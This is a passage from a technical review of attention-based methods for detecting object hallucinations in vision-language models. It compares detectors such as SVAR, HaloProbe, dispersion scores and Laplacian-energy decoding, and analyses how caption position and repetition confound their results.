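SVAR needs no training, but someone must choose the layers for each model. Jiang and colleagues used layers 5 to 18 for both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, 3 to 13 for Shikra and 3 to 14 for MiniGPT-4. Setting a threshold also requires some labelled captions from each model, because typical scores differ widely between models. Real objects had an average score of 1.50 in the larger LLaVA-1.5 and 5.86 in Shikra.

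Another weakness appears with Shikra, which gives the image very high attention in nearly all layers. In the selected range, attention averages about 53% for real objects and 49% for hallucinated ones, a small difference compared with the variation within each group. SVAR's AUROC was only 68%, slightly below the 70% for internal confidence.

A detector also needs access to the attention weights. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention process the input in blocks and never store the full grid of weights, so a detector must either use a slower implementation or recompute the weights from the stored keys. Recomputing them should take little computation because a detector needs only one row of the grid for each object, but it requires custom code. In tests by Hoang-Xuan and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 needed 18 GB of memory with SVAR, compared with 16 GB for a detector based only on the output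 probabilities and 30 GB for internal confidence.

False alarms become a bigger problem as models hallucinate less, because more of the objects a detector checks are real. Hsu and colleagues found that 28.2% of the objects in LLaVA-1.5's output were hallucinated, compared with 5.7% to 8.9% for newer models from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision-2 families. If 70 of 1,000 mentioned objects are hallucinated, a detector that catches 35% of hallucinated objects and flags 10% of real ones will correctly flag about 25 objects and wrongly flag 93, so about one warning in five will be right.

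Low image attention also can't distinguish a false claim from a mention that makes no claim. "No cars are visible" names cars correctly even though there are none. Hsu and colleagues collected such mentions in captions by the five models and set SVAR's threshold so that it flagged 10% of ordinary real objects:

| Type of mention | Example | Flagged by SVAR |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "no people are visible" | 97–100% |
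| Purpose | "a bench for people to sit on" | 66–83% |
| Uncertain | "possibly a bird" | 48–67% |
| Depiction | "a painting of a ship" | 4–22% |

Depictions probably do better because the model can attend to the ship in the painting, but it can't attend to people who aren't in the image.

In LLaVA-1.5, such mentions make up only 1.3% of all object mentions, so they hardly affect the older results. In the newer models, they make up 4% to 5%, not far below the share that are actual hallucinations. CHAIR counts about half of them as hallucinations, and they account for 28% to 37% of the hallucinated objects it finds in the newer models' captions. A detector can therefore appear accurate on these models partly because its errors match errors in the labels.

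### Predicting errors before the first word

SVAR can score an object only when the model is about to name it. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucination before the model generates anything. They gave eight models 10,000 questions about images from six benchmarks, about two thirds of them yes/no questions. GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained a hallucination. They trained small networks to predict that judgement from three kinds of internal vectors: the image encoder's average output, the vector at the last image token and the vector at the end of the question.

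The vector at the end of the question worked best for seven of the eight models. It gave an average AUROC of 87% when taken from the final layer, with a maximum of 93% for Gemma 3. The other two vectors each averaged about 69%. The best layer varied by model, so this method also needs to be adapted to each model. For Qwen2.5-VL, the image encoder's output alone gave 79%, which suggests that some errors can be predicted from the image before the language model processes it.

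These scores aren't directly comparable with SVAR's, because Kogilathota and colleagues predicted whether a whole answer would contain an error. On average, the models hallucinated in 47% of answers about time and video but in only 7% of answers about attributes such as colour, so a network could score fairly well just by recognising the type of question. That can't fully explain the scores, since the AUROC was still 86% among attribute questions. Among questions about time and video, it was only 46%, slightly worse than chance.

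HALP also can't indicate which part of a long caption is wrong, because it gives the whole caption one score. Hsu and colleagues applied it to individual objects, using a threshold that flagged 10% of the real ones, and it caught only 14% to 23% of the hallucinated ones. Lookback Lens, a classifier trained on how each head divides its attention between the prompt and the generated text, caught 54% to 71%. HALP is better suited to deciding whether a model should answer at all or pass the question to a stronger one.

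## Do hallucinated objects still get less image attention once position and repetition are controlled?

In LLaVA-1.5, hallucinated objects get about as much image attention as real ones when both appear at the same point in a caption and neither has been mentioned before. Most of the difference that SVAR detects seems to come from where in the caption the two kinds of object appear. Newer models may differ. The pattern of attention across individual heads still helps identify hallucinations.

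Zohrabi and colleagues examined LLaVA-1.5's captions for 5,000 COCO images. For each object token, they averaged image attention over all the heads in layers 5 to 18, the same layers as SVAR, but counted only the 20 image tokens with the most attention. They then compared real and hallucinated objects separately at each position in the caption.

Attention fell with position for both real and hallucinated objects. At most positions, hallucinated objects received at least as much attention as real ones. But real objects had the higher average when all positions were pooled.

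### How pooling reverses the result

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It can happen here because hallucinated objects tend to come later, when all objects get less attention. The table shows the effect with invented numbers.

| | Real objects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Image attention early in the caption | 0.30 | 0.32 |
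| Image attention late in the caption | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Share of objects that come early | 80% | 20% |
| Average over the whole caption | 0.276 | 0.224 |

Hallucinated objects get more attention than real ones in both halves of the caption. But their overall average is lower because 80% of them appear in the late half, where attention is lower, while 80% of real objects appear in the early half. The average is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.276 for real objects and 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.224 for hallucinated ones. If 80% of hallucinated objects also appeared early, their average would be 0.296, higher than that of real objects.

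Measurements from eight models in the IKOD study are consistent with this explanation. Suppose, roughly in line with those measurements, that attention falls linearly over the caption to 40% of its starting value, and that real objects appear on average 45% of the way through and hallucinated objects 60%. Position alone would then give hallucinated objects about 12% less attention (0.64 of the starting value against 0.73). The differences in the study were no larger than that.

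The pooled difference can still help a detector, but it doesn't show that the model attends less to the image for a hallucinated object than for a real one at the same position.

### Repeated mentions

Repetition is a second confounder. Zohrabi and colleagues found that the first mention of an object in a caption tends to get more image attention than later ones, even if the object is hallucinated. Captions repeat real objects more often and usually mention a hallucinated object only once. At any given position, mentions of real objects therefore include more repeats, which lowers their average image attention.

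For example, suppose that at some position, first mentions get an image attention of 0.20 and repeated mentions get 0.14, whether or not the object is real. If 50% of the real objects and 90% of the hallucinated ones are first mentions, the averages are 0.170 for real objects and 0.194 for hallucinated ones. Hallucinated objects get more attention on average, but only because more of them are first mentions.

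Position makes real objects appear to get more attention than hallucinated ones, while repetition makes them appear to get less. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention largely disappeared. Their results are therefore better evidence that real and hallucinated objects get equal attention than that hallucinated objects get more.

For first mentions, image attention in the first ten layers fell quickly as the caption grew and was about the same for real and hallucinated objects. In the last ten layers, it stayed fairly stable, and hallucinated objects sometimes received more than real ones. Position should therefore distort comparisons much more in the early layers than in the late ones.

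### Changing an object's position

Objects that come late in a caption may also differ from early ones in size or in how easy they are to recognise. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, addressed this by changing the position of the same object. They selected objects from the fifth sentence onwards in captions by the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. For each one, they deleted all the sentences before the one that mentioned it and recalculated several detection scores. SVAR then indicated a lower risk of hallucination for the same objects.

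Deleting sentences removes their content as well as their length, so in a second version the researchers replaced the earlier sentences with text that suited the task but was unrelated to the image. This hardly changed the SVAR scores. They estimate that position accounts for about 93% of the change in SVAR after deletion, and for 98% of the change in PAS, the score based on attention to generated text. Dilution would produce this result, since it depends on how much attention the earlier text draws, not on whether that text describes the image.

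Chen, Yang and colleagues also kept the captions but replaced each image with a plain grey one. If SVAR measured whether the model had found the object in the image, it should have stopped separating real from hallucinated objects. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, SVAR and PAS performed almost as well as before, while detectors based on the model's output probabilities dropped to chance or below. Other models showed a few exceptions, where a score seemed to depend on both position and image.

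In another test, the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious things first. For a fair comparison, they used only objects that the model mentioned with both this prompt and the ordinary one. Hallucinations came much earlier in the caption with the new prompt, and SVAR and PAS did little better than chance. The result also supports the idea that captions normally start with the objects that are easiest to recognise.

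For older models, position is about as good a detector as SVAR. The table gives AUROC in percent for 5,000 COCO images, counting only the first mention of each object.

| Model | SVAR | Position alone |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 81.1 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| InternVL2 | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 79.3 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 76.2 | 72.2 |

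SVAR did 4 to 5 points better than position in the three newer models. Repetition can't explain this, because the test left out repeated mentions. Image attention may therefore contain more information about hallucination in these models than in LLaVA-1.5.

Part of the advantage could come from phrases such as "no people are visible", which are more common in newer models' captions and which SVAR and CHAIR both often misclassify as hallucinations. But Chen, Yang and colleagues report that their results are robust to errors in CHAIR's labels.

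For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, they also trained a classifier on position and then added SVAR and PAS as inputs. The two scores contributed no useful information beyond position.

### A detector that treats position separately

If position and repetition predict hallucination so well, a detector should use them. But a network that receives them together with thousands of attention values may rely on these two easier signals and learn little from the attention values. Zohrabi and colleagues' detector, HaloProbe, avoids this by training two networks separately.

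The main network has 4,102 inputs. Of these, 4,096 describe attention to the 20 most attended image tokens. They are the average weight and the entropy for each of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads, both at the step that predicts the object and at the next step. Three more inputs measure the model's confidence in its choice of word, and the last three are the object's position, how often the caption repeats it, and whether this is the first mention.

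The researchers balanced this network's training data. Among objects with the same position and repetition, they duplicated examples from the smaller group until half were real and half hallucinated. Position and repetition alone then can't predict whether an object is hallucinated, so the network has to use attention and confidence.

Balancing the data also removes useful information, because objects mentioned early in ordinary captions are more likely to be real. A second, much smaller network supplies this information. It learns from the original, unbalanced data and estimates the probability that an object is real from position and repetition alone. This estimate is a prior, made before considering the other evidence.

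HaloProbe combines the two estimates using Bayes' rule:

probability that the object is real = fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

Here f is the main network's estimate and g is the prior. On the balanced data, f / (1 − f) estimates how much more likely the attention and confidence values are for a real object than for a hallucinated one. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds, g / (1 − g), gives the final odds.

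For example, suppose the main network gives an object a 0.3 probability of being real. If the object comes early and the prior is 0.9, the combined probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If it comes late and the prior is 0.6, the combined probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or 39%. HaloProbe would therefore accept the early object and flag the late one on the same internal evidence. When the main network's output favors neither outcome (f = 0.5), the combined probability equals the prior.

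### How well HaloProbe works

On LLaVA-1.5 captions for 500 COCO images, HaloProbe reached an AUROC of 93.5% and an accuracy of 90.0%. Its AUROC was 93.6% for MiniGPT-4 and 91.8% for Shikra. Zohrabi and colleagues compare the LLaVA-1.5 result with the roughly 90% AUROC and 84.5% accuracy of Jiang and colleagues' network, but they took those figures from the earlier paper, which used different images.

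The accuracies are especially hard to compare because real objects made up about 70% of the cases in Jiang and colleagues' sample but about 84% in the HaloProbe test, which makes high accuracy easier to reach in the HaloProbe test. The higher share may come partly from counting repeated mentions, since captions repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones.

The comparison of recall is misleading too. HaloProbe's 95.8% is the share of real objects it recognises, whereas the earlier network's 72% must refer to hallucinated objects. HaloProbe's accuracy, precision and recall imply that it caught about 60% of the hallucinated objects and wrongly flagged about 4% of the real ones. The earlier network caught more hallucinated objects but had a higher false alarm rate, about 10%. The paper's comparison with EAZY, another detector, is also indirect, because EAZY's accuracy of 78.8% comes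 from 200 images chosen to induce hallucinations.

To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers replaced some of them with random noise:

| Inputs that HaloProbe could use | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | 90.0 |
| Attention and confidence | 92.1 | 88.1 |
| Everything except attention | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| Position, repetition and first mention | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| None | 50.1 | 84.6 |

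A detector given only position, repetition and first mention reached an AUROC of 81.7%, close to what SVAR achieves in some studies. But its accuracy was slightly lower than that of a detector with no useful inputs, which could do little better than call every object real. Attention was the most valuable input. Removing it lowered AUROC by more than ten points, while removing the confidence measures lowered it by less than one.

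However, the result for attention and confidence doesn't show how much they add beyond position, because a network can estimate position from attention values. In a more informative test, real and hallucinated objects had the same distribution of positions, and the main network's AUROC fell from 92.3% to 87.7%, still far above chance.

The attention inputs therefore seem to contain information beyond position, even though average image attention contains little or none. Averaging hides differences between heads. If one head attends more to the image for real objects and another attends more for hallucinated objects, their average could be the same for both groups, but a network given each head's attention separately could tell the groups apart. The inputs also include entropy, so HaloProbe can use the spread of attention as well as the amount.

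Some of the remaining 87.7% could still come from other clues. The test balanced position but not repetition, which the main network also receives. Attention values can also reflect the caption's wording, and Hsu and colleagues showed that wording alone can help identify hallucinated objects.

On this test, balanced training raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6% but barely changed AUROC, which was 87.6% with unbalanced training. A harder test used only hallucinated objects near the start of the caption (positions 10 to 30) and real objects near the end (positions 110 to 130). HaloProbe classified 62.3% of these correctly, compared with 52.7% for an ordinary classifier. Separating the prior helped, but objects in unusual positions remained hard to classify.

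### The ablation on captions

Each input's contribution looks different when the detector is used to reduce hallucination. Zohrabi and colleagues used HaloProbe either to choose between continuations of a caption or to mark objects for another model to remove. Without HaloProbe, about 52% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained a hallucinated object. The table gives averages over three decoding and editing set-ups.

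| Version of HaloProbe | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 19.4 | 5.5 |
| Without separate attention values for each head | 22.0 | 7.0 |
| Without balanced training and the separate prior | 25.8 | 7.1 |
| Without position and repetition | 36.1 | 10.1 |

Here, position and repetition mattered much more than per-head attention, although attention was the most valuable input for detection. The results may differ because AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the objects, while CHAIR also depends on how many it flags. Without position and repetition, HaloProbe may have ranked the objects almost as well but flagged fewer of them.

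CHAIR_S also doesn't penalise a detector for removing real objects. Deleting every object near the end of a caption would lower CHAIR_S considerably, because most hallucinations occur there, but it would also delete many real objects. Removing real objects does raise CHAIR_I, because the remaining hallucinated objects become a larger share of all mentions. The ablation results don't include the number of objects each version left in the captions, so the small effect of per-head attention values on CHAIR_S doesn't show that those values are nearly useless.

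### Other studies that find no simple difference

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found no systematic difference in image attention between real and hallucinated objects, even without controlling for position. They asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe 500 COCO images and measured how much attention each generated token gave to all the image tokens. For words that name objects, image attention was fairly low in layers 3 to 19, rose in layers 20 to 27 and then fell again. In layers 20 to 27, the average was about the same for real and hallucinated objects. Image attention was much lower for other words.

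The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports the same result for three more models, with no statistically significant difference between real and hallucinated objects in any of them. The comparison uses the layers where each model attends most to the image, which are 22 to 29 in the larger LLaVA-1.5, 19 to 29 in Shikra and 15 to 28 in Qwen2-VL. Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that hallucination depends on what the model attends to rather than how much, and built a detector that checks whether the attended patches match the word.

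Their result doesn't directly contradict SVAR, which uses earlier layers. Wang, Yang and colleagues made their main comparison in layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5, counting from 1. Jiang and colleagues count from 0, so they number these layers 19 to 26. They associate them with semantic refinement, and SVAR covers the stage before that.

*Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averaged image attention over all 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5 and compared 1,000 faithful samples with 1,000 hallucinated ones, both at the latest text position and over the latest 32. The distributions overlapped heavily in both cases, and image attention was not significantly lower for the hallucinated samples.

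With this many samples, a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations would probably have been significant. In the original study, SVAR differed between real and hallucinated objects by about 0.9 standard deviations, so sample size doesn't explain the disagreement. Averaging over all layers could hide a difference present in only some of them. Averaging over 32 positions also mixes object words with many other words, though the measurement at a single position avoids this problem.

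Yu and colleagues argue that some heads attend to the system prompt instead of the image when the model hallucinates. A score based on attention to the system prompt separated the two groups with an AUROC of 82%. However, the score weighted each head based on how well that head separated the same 2,000 samples, which can make random differences look meaningful. If the 1,024 heads were independent and unrelated to hallucination, the procedure would still give an AUROC of about 84%.

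Real attention heads are correlated, so the actual inflation is probably smaller. But the test doesn't show that attention to the system prompt is a better signal than attention to the image, because the researchers calculated total image attention as an unweighted average across heads. A fair comparison would treat both the same way and use new samples for the final test.

### Questions instead of captions

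Yes/no questions avoid the problem of position because the answer comes in the first word. In *Verb Mirage*, Wang, Liu and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP about actions. They compared image attention in the last layer between correct and hallucinated answers.

Hallucinated answers had less image attention than correct ones when the correct answer was "yes", but more when it was "no". On multiple-choice questions, there was no clear difference.

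In these results, image attention may depend on whether the model answers "yes" or "no" rather than on whether the answer is right. Wrong answers had less image attention than correct ones when the correct answer was "yes", and more when it was "no", so "yes" went with more image attention in both cases.

The group of wrong "no" answers must also be small for LLaVA-1.5, because the model answered "yes" to more than 97% of the questions about actions that were in the image. The last layer may be a poor place to look for visual evidence, since Jiang and colleagues found low image attention in the final layers. The study is therefore weak evidence about objects in captions, but it shows that more image attention doesn't always mean a more accurate answer.

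Zohrabi and colleagues allowed for this when they adapted HaloProbe to yes/no questions by treating the model's answer as an external clue, like position in a caption. On POPE questions about COCO images, using HaloProbe to choose the final answer raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 86.8% to 90.7%.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things under the same name. In the table, layer numbers follow each paper.

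| Study | Layers | Image tokens | Controls for position? | Which objects or answers get more image attention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 5–18 | All | No | Real objects |
| Zohrabi and colleagues | 5–18 | Top 20 | Yes | Neither, for first mentions |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | 20–27 | All | No | Neither |
| Yu and colleagues | All | All | No | Neither |
| *Verb Mirage* | Last | All | Not needed | Depends on the correct answer |

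The choice of layers may explain much of the disagreement about captions. Image attention falls quickly with position in the early layers but stays fairly stable in the late ones, so pooling all positions should create a larger difference between real and hallucinated objects in the layers that SVAR uses than in layers 20 to 27. This would explain why Jiang and colleagues found a difference and Wang, Yang and colleagues did not, although both pooled all positions.

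In their study of dynamic attention localization, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that real objects had higher average image attention than hallucinated ones in every layer of Shikra, including those where Wang, Yang and colleagues found no significant difference. A small difference may be significant in one sample and not in another, and the two groups may have used different prompts or counted repeated mentions differently.

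The choice of image tokens could also matter. Visual sinks receive several times as much attention as other image tokens, so many of them are probably among the top 20. Averaging only those 20 tokens gives the sinks more influence than adding up all 576, and could hide a difference in attention to the rest of the image. But this is unlikely to be the main reason Zohrabi and colleagues found no difference, because SVAR counts all the image tokens and also fell to chance when Hsu and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5's objects at matched positions.

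If falling image attention makes every object late in the caption more likely to be wrong, real and hallucinated objects at the same late position could have equal attention even though the fall caused some of the errors. Comparisons that control for position therefore can't rule out this general effect, but they do count against the idea that a model attends unusually little to the image when it names a particular hallucinated object.

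More precise comparisons seem to be missing. One would measure image attention in newer models for first mentions at the same position, to test whether SVAR's advantage over position comes from the amount of attention. Another would compare the same word, such as "chair", at the same position in captions of images with and without a chair, so that differences between types of object don't affect the result.

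Researchers could also compare hallucinated objects with small or partly hidden real ones, which resemble them more than the large objects that usually open a caption do. Leaving out visual sinks, or weighting attention by the value vectors, would show whether the model gets different amounts of useful visual information for real and hallucinated objects even when total attention to the image is equal.

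## Does where the model looks reveal more than how much it looks?

Several newer detectors use which image patches the model attends to, how its attention is spread over them, or what the patches contain. In most tests so far, these detectors have separated real from hallucinated objects better than SVAR, the measure of total attention to the image used by Jiang and colleagues. But none of the studies compared objects at the same position in a caption, so part of the advantage may come from position.

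A model can give image tokens the same total attention whether it attends to the object it names or to bare ground. The location of that attention could distinguish these cases.

### Reading the attended patches

Wang, Yang and colleagues, who found similar amounts of image attention for real and hallucinated objects in layers 20 to 27, built a detector that examines what the model attends to in those layers. It needs no training. For each generated token, their logit-lens consistency check does the following:

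1. It averages the token's image attention over layers 20 to 27. If the average is above 0.15, it treats the token as an object word, since other words get much less.
2. It selects the three image tokens with the most attention in these layers.
3. It applies the logit lens to each of them and takes the most probable word.
4. It compares these words with the generated word, using the dictionary database WordNet or another measure of similarity with a cut-off of 0.8. "Vehicle" can therefore support "car". Without a match, it flags the object as hallucinated.

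In one example, the model writes "suitcase" while attending to patches that show a suitcase. The lens decodes these patches as "suit" and "lug", apparently the first pieces of "suitcase" and "luggage", so the suitcase passes the check. In another, the model writes "cell phone" while attending to a blurry patch on the ground. The lens doesn't decode this patch as a phone, so the check flags the phone.

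Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the check on LLaVA-1.5 captions of 500 COCO images:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Output uncertainty | 0.597 | 0.642 |
| SVAR | 0.650 | 0.722 |
| Internal confidence | 0.672 | 0.691 |
| Consistency check | 0.787 | 0.796 |

Precision depends on the share of hallucinated objects in the test. If half the objects were hallucinated and the scores followed bell curves, SVAR's figures imply an AUROC of about 73%, close to its value in the original study. Again assuming half were hallucinated, the consistency check caught 80% of the hallucinated objects and wrongly flagged about 22% of the real ones. At those rates, only about half of its warnings would be correct in ordinary captions with 20% hallucinated objects.

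The comparison with internal confidence is the most relevant to location. Internal confidence searches every image token, so a phone-like reading from any of them can support "phone", even if the model was attending elsewhere. The consistency check counts only the patches the model attended to. This may explain its better results, although the two methods also match words differently.

The check can miss hallucinated objects. If the image token itself contains the wrong information, for example because the encoder has mistaken a dark rectangle for a phone, the reading will match the false word. The check also skips hallucinated objects whose image attention is below 0.15. Visual sinks could cause the opposite error, making a real object look hallucinated, by filling the three places with readings unrelated to it.

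### Compact and scattered attention

Attention to a real object should form a compact patch on the map, while attention without a clear target should scatter. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, turned this idea into an attention dispersion score. In each layer, they average the attention map over all heads and keep the 10% of patches with the most attention, about 58 of LLaVA-1.5's 576. They group patches that touch, including diagonally, and discard very small groups, which are often sinks. The score is

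dispersion = (1 − m) × H

Here m is the attention on the remaining groups, and H is the entropy of the attention on the other 90% of patches, scaled to a maximum of 1. A low score means that much of the attention falls on large, connected groups or that the rest is concentrated on a few patches.

The score depends on both the shape of the attention map and the amount of image attention, because the formula counts m as a share of all attention, including attention to text. A drop in image attention alone can therefore make attention appear slightly more scattered. For example, suppose half of the image attention falls on the large groups and H is 0.9. If image attention is 0.20, dispersion is 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.81. If image attention falls to 0.12 and the shape of the map stays the same, dispersion rises to 0.94 × 0.9 = 0.85.

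A second score measures whether the model represents any part of the image similarly to the object word. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity between the object token's vector and every image token's vector in the same layer, then average the highest 5%. In one example, high similarities for a real television clustered on the television, while similarities for a hallucinated table were low across the image.

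The detector feeds both scores from every layer to an ordinary classifier. Nguyen and colleagues used captions of 4,000 COCO images, 90% for training and 10% for testing, and GPT-4o labelled the hallucinated objects. The table shows AUROC in percent for their best classifier.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | 75 | 68 | 87 |
| Internal confidence | 85 | 89 | 89 |
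| Dispersion and similarity | 88 | 94 | 94 |

The advantage over SVAR is uncertain because SVAR's results vary within the paper. In a supplementary test, a network trained on SVAR's features reached 85–88% on the three models, and adding both new scores raised this to 89–90%. The new scores added 2 to 4 points in this test, compared with differences of 7 to 26 points in the table.

Another supplementary test suggests that no single part of the network produces the result. The classifier's AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 was between 65% and 72% with dispersion scores from only one group of layers, and 86% with scores from all layers. None of the separate groups included the first five layers, where image attention falls quickly as the caption grows, so some of the improvement could come from information about position in the caption.

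### Laplacian energy

Entropy ignores where patches are in relation to one another. Four equally attended patches have the same entropy whether they touch or lie in opposite corners of the image. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, use a measure that does depend on neighbours. For each patch, the discrete Laplacian is

L = sum of the weights on the four adjacent patches − 4 × the patch's own weight

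Positions outside the image count as zero. The Laplacian energy of a head is the square root of the sum of its squared L values, and the energy of a layer is the average over its heads. The table compares two 3 by 3 maps, each with a total attention of 0.4. Slashes separate the rows of each map.

| | Compact | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.1, 0.1, 0 / 0.1, 0.1, 0 / 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0.1 / 0, 0, 0 / 0.1, 0, 0.1 |
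| Laplacian | −0.2, −0.2, 0.1 / −0.2, −0.2, 0.1 / 0.1, 0.1, 0 | −0.4, 0.2, −0.4 / 0.2, 0, 0.2 / −0.4, 0.2, −0.4 |
| Sum of squares | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Energy | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The scattered map has twice the energy, but putting all 0.4 of the attention on the centre patch doubles the energy again, to 1.79. High energy can therefore mean scattered attention, sharp focus on a small object, or a strong sink. Energy also rises with the amount of attention, because doubling every weight doubles the energy. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their score combines the shape of the attention with its amount.

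Their decoding method, LaSCD, uses the energy to choose layers. When LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "Yes" to "Is the cricket bat under the batter's body?", energy peaked in a middle layer where the probability of "Yes" was starting to rise. Energy was lowest in a later layer, the only one in that part of the network where "No" was more probable than "Yes". Image attention, by contrast, was highest in the layer that produced the wrong answer.

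At each step, LaSCD finds the layer with the highest energy between layers 8 and 29. It uses the logit lens to get an early set of logits from that layer, and then calculates

adjusted logits = 1.1 × final logits − 0.1 × peak-layer logits

Suppose the final logits are 5.0 for "Yes" and 4.9 for "No", and the peak-layer logits are 4.0 and 2.0. The adjusted logits are 5.10 and 5.19, so the answer changes to "No". The method penalises words with high peak-layer logits. Only words that are reasonably probable in the final layer are eligible. An optional step adds a multiple of the logits from the layer with the lowest energy.

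To justify this choice of layers, Cao and colleagues examined questions that the model had answered wrongly in the hallucination part of MME, a yes/no benchmark. The layer with the most image attention favoured the right answer for 7.7% of these questions, and the layer with the lowest energy did so for 43%.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the sample includes only cases where the final answer was wrong. In such a sample, a layer that usually agrees with the final answer must score close to zero, while one that chose between "yes" and "no" at random would score 50%. The 43% shows that the low-energy layer often disagrees with the final answer, but not that it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. To show that, Cao and colleagues would also need to measure how often the layer disagrees when the final answer is correct.

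The results on captions are stronger evidence that the method is useful. With the optional step included, LaSCD reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 50.0% to 40.6% and its CHAIR_I from 15.4% to 11.8%. Recall rose slightly, from 77.1% to 77.6%, and the captions stayed about the same length. Cao and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the layers:

| Basis for choosing layers | CHAIR_S (%) |
|---|---|
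| No intervention | 50.0 |
| Image attention | 48.0 |
| Entropy | 45.6 |
| Always layer 20 | 45.4 |
| Energy along a line of patches | 40.8 |
| Energy on the grid | 40.6 |

Energy worked better than image attention or entropy. But always using layer 20 gave almost half the improvement without using attention. Treating the patches as one long line, which ignores the neighbours above and below, also worked nearly as well as treating them as a grid.

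The results for InstructBLIP also cast doubt on the spatial explanation. The model's 32 image tokens don't correspond to places in the image, and because they don't form a square grid, LaSCD calculates energy along their order in the sequence. Average accuracy on POPE still rose from 76.3% to 84.9%. Scattered attention over the image can't explain that improvement, so the energy may partly measure something else, such as how unevenly a layer distributes its attention.

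### Attention that moves between layers

A map from one layer also doesn't show how attention changes across layers. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (*Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, 2026) tracked these changes in LLaVA-1.5 on 100 COCO images. In each layer, they separated the heads that attended to the image much more than average from those that attended to it much less. In the middle layers, the high-attention heads focused on relevant parts of the image. Towards the last layers, the overall attention map became less like theirs and more like that of the low-attention heads in layer 1.

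Yang, Yuan and colleagues conclude that hallucination results from this return to an early, uninformative pattern. But their averages don't separate real from hallucinated objects, so the model could be returning to this pattern whenever it writes a word.

Their method, CLVA, tries to reverse the drift. In the later layers, it multiplies attention weights by 15 on patches that stand out in the middle-layer map and by 0.1 on patches that stand out in the layer 1 map. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S fell from 53.0% to 48.0%, its CHAIR_I fell from 15.2% to 12.7%, and recall rose from 76.7% to 80.2%. (The paper's table has the two CHAIR columns the wrong way round for this model.)

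The improvement doesn't isolate the effect of location, because CLVA can also change how much attention the image gets. If the image has 15% of the attention, including 5% on the favoured patches, multiplying that 5% by 15 and rescaling all the weights raises the image's share to 50%. Reversing the adjustments changes both the location and the amount of attention. On POPE questions about randomly chosen objects, it lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 86.2%, while the normal version raised it to 88.3%.

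Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, did compare real and hallucinated objects. Their detector, CADMP, first averages each layer's image attention over the heads and rescales it to sum to one, which removes the total amount. It then measures the change from one layer to the next with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

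K = Σ p_new × log(p_new / p_old)

The sum runs over all the image tokens. If two patches each get half the attention in both layers, K is zero. If their shares change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, K is about 0.37. In Qwen2.5-VL's captions of 5,000 COCO images, these changes were larger for hallucinated objects, especially in layers 8 to 16.

CADMP also tests whether the object word depends on the patches the model attended to. It finds the largest change between layers and takes the attention map from just before that change. It then replaces the most attended 30% of the image with grey, runs the model again on the same text and measures how much the probability of the object word changes. A small network receives the layer-to-layer changes, the probability before and after masking, and the difference between the two, which makes 34 inputs for LLaVA-1.5.

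Wen and colleagues tested the parts separately on COCO captions, with no image shared between the training and test data. The values are AUROC in percent.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | 80.9 | 74.2 | 82.5 |
| Masking only | 72.8 | 66.1 | 57.8 |
| Changes between layers only | 85.7 | 80.3 | 86.3 |
| Both | 87.4 | 82.6 | 87.1 |

Most of the performance comes from the changes between layers. Masking may add little because the caption often makes the word easy to guess. After a mention of an airport, for example, "suitcase" may remain probable even if a grey mask covers the suitcase.

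The result also depends on the whole series of changes in attention across layers. For LLaVA-1.5, AUROC was 88.0% with the full series but 72.7% when the researchers replaced the series with its largest value. A single abrupt shift is therefore a much weaker warning sign than the full pattern, though the pattern is harder to interpret.

### Could position explain these results too?

Rescaling the attention map, as CADMP does, removes the direct effect of dilution but not necessarily the effect of an object's position in the caption. In examples from Jung and colleagues, attention drifts to unrelated patches as the caption grows. If this happens often, late objects will tend to have different attention maps from early ones whether or not they are hallucinated, and a trained classifier could use the difference to estimate position.

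Yes/no questions avoid this problem. On POPE questions to LLaVA-1.5, Nguyen and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 75%, compared with 70% for internal confidence and 37% for SVAR. Position can't explain the 75%, so the shape of the attention and the similarity scores seem to carry some information besides position. But the result is well below the 88% on captions.

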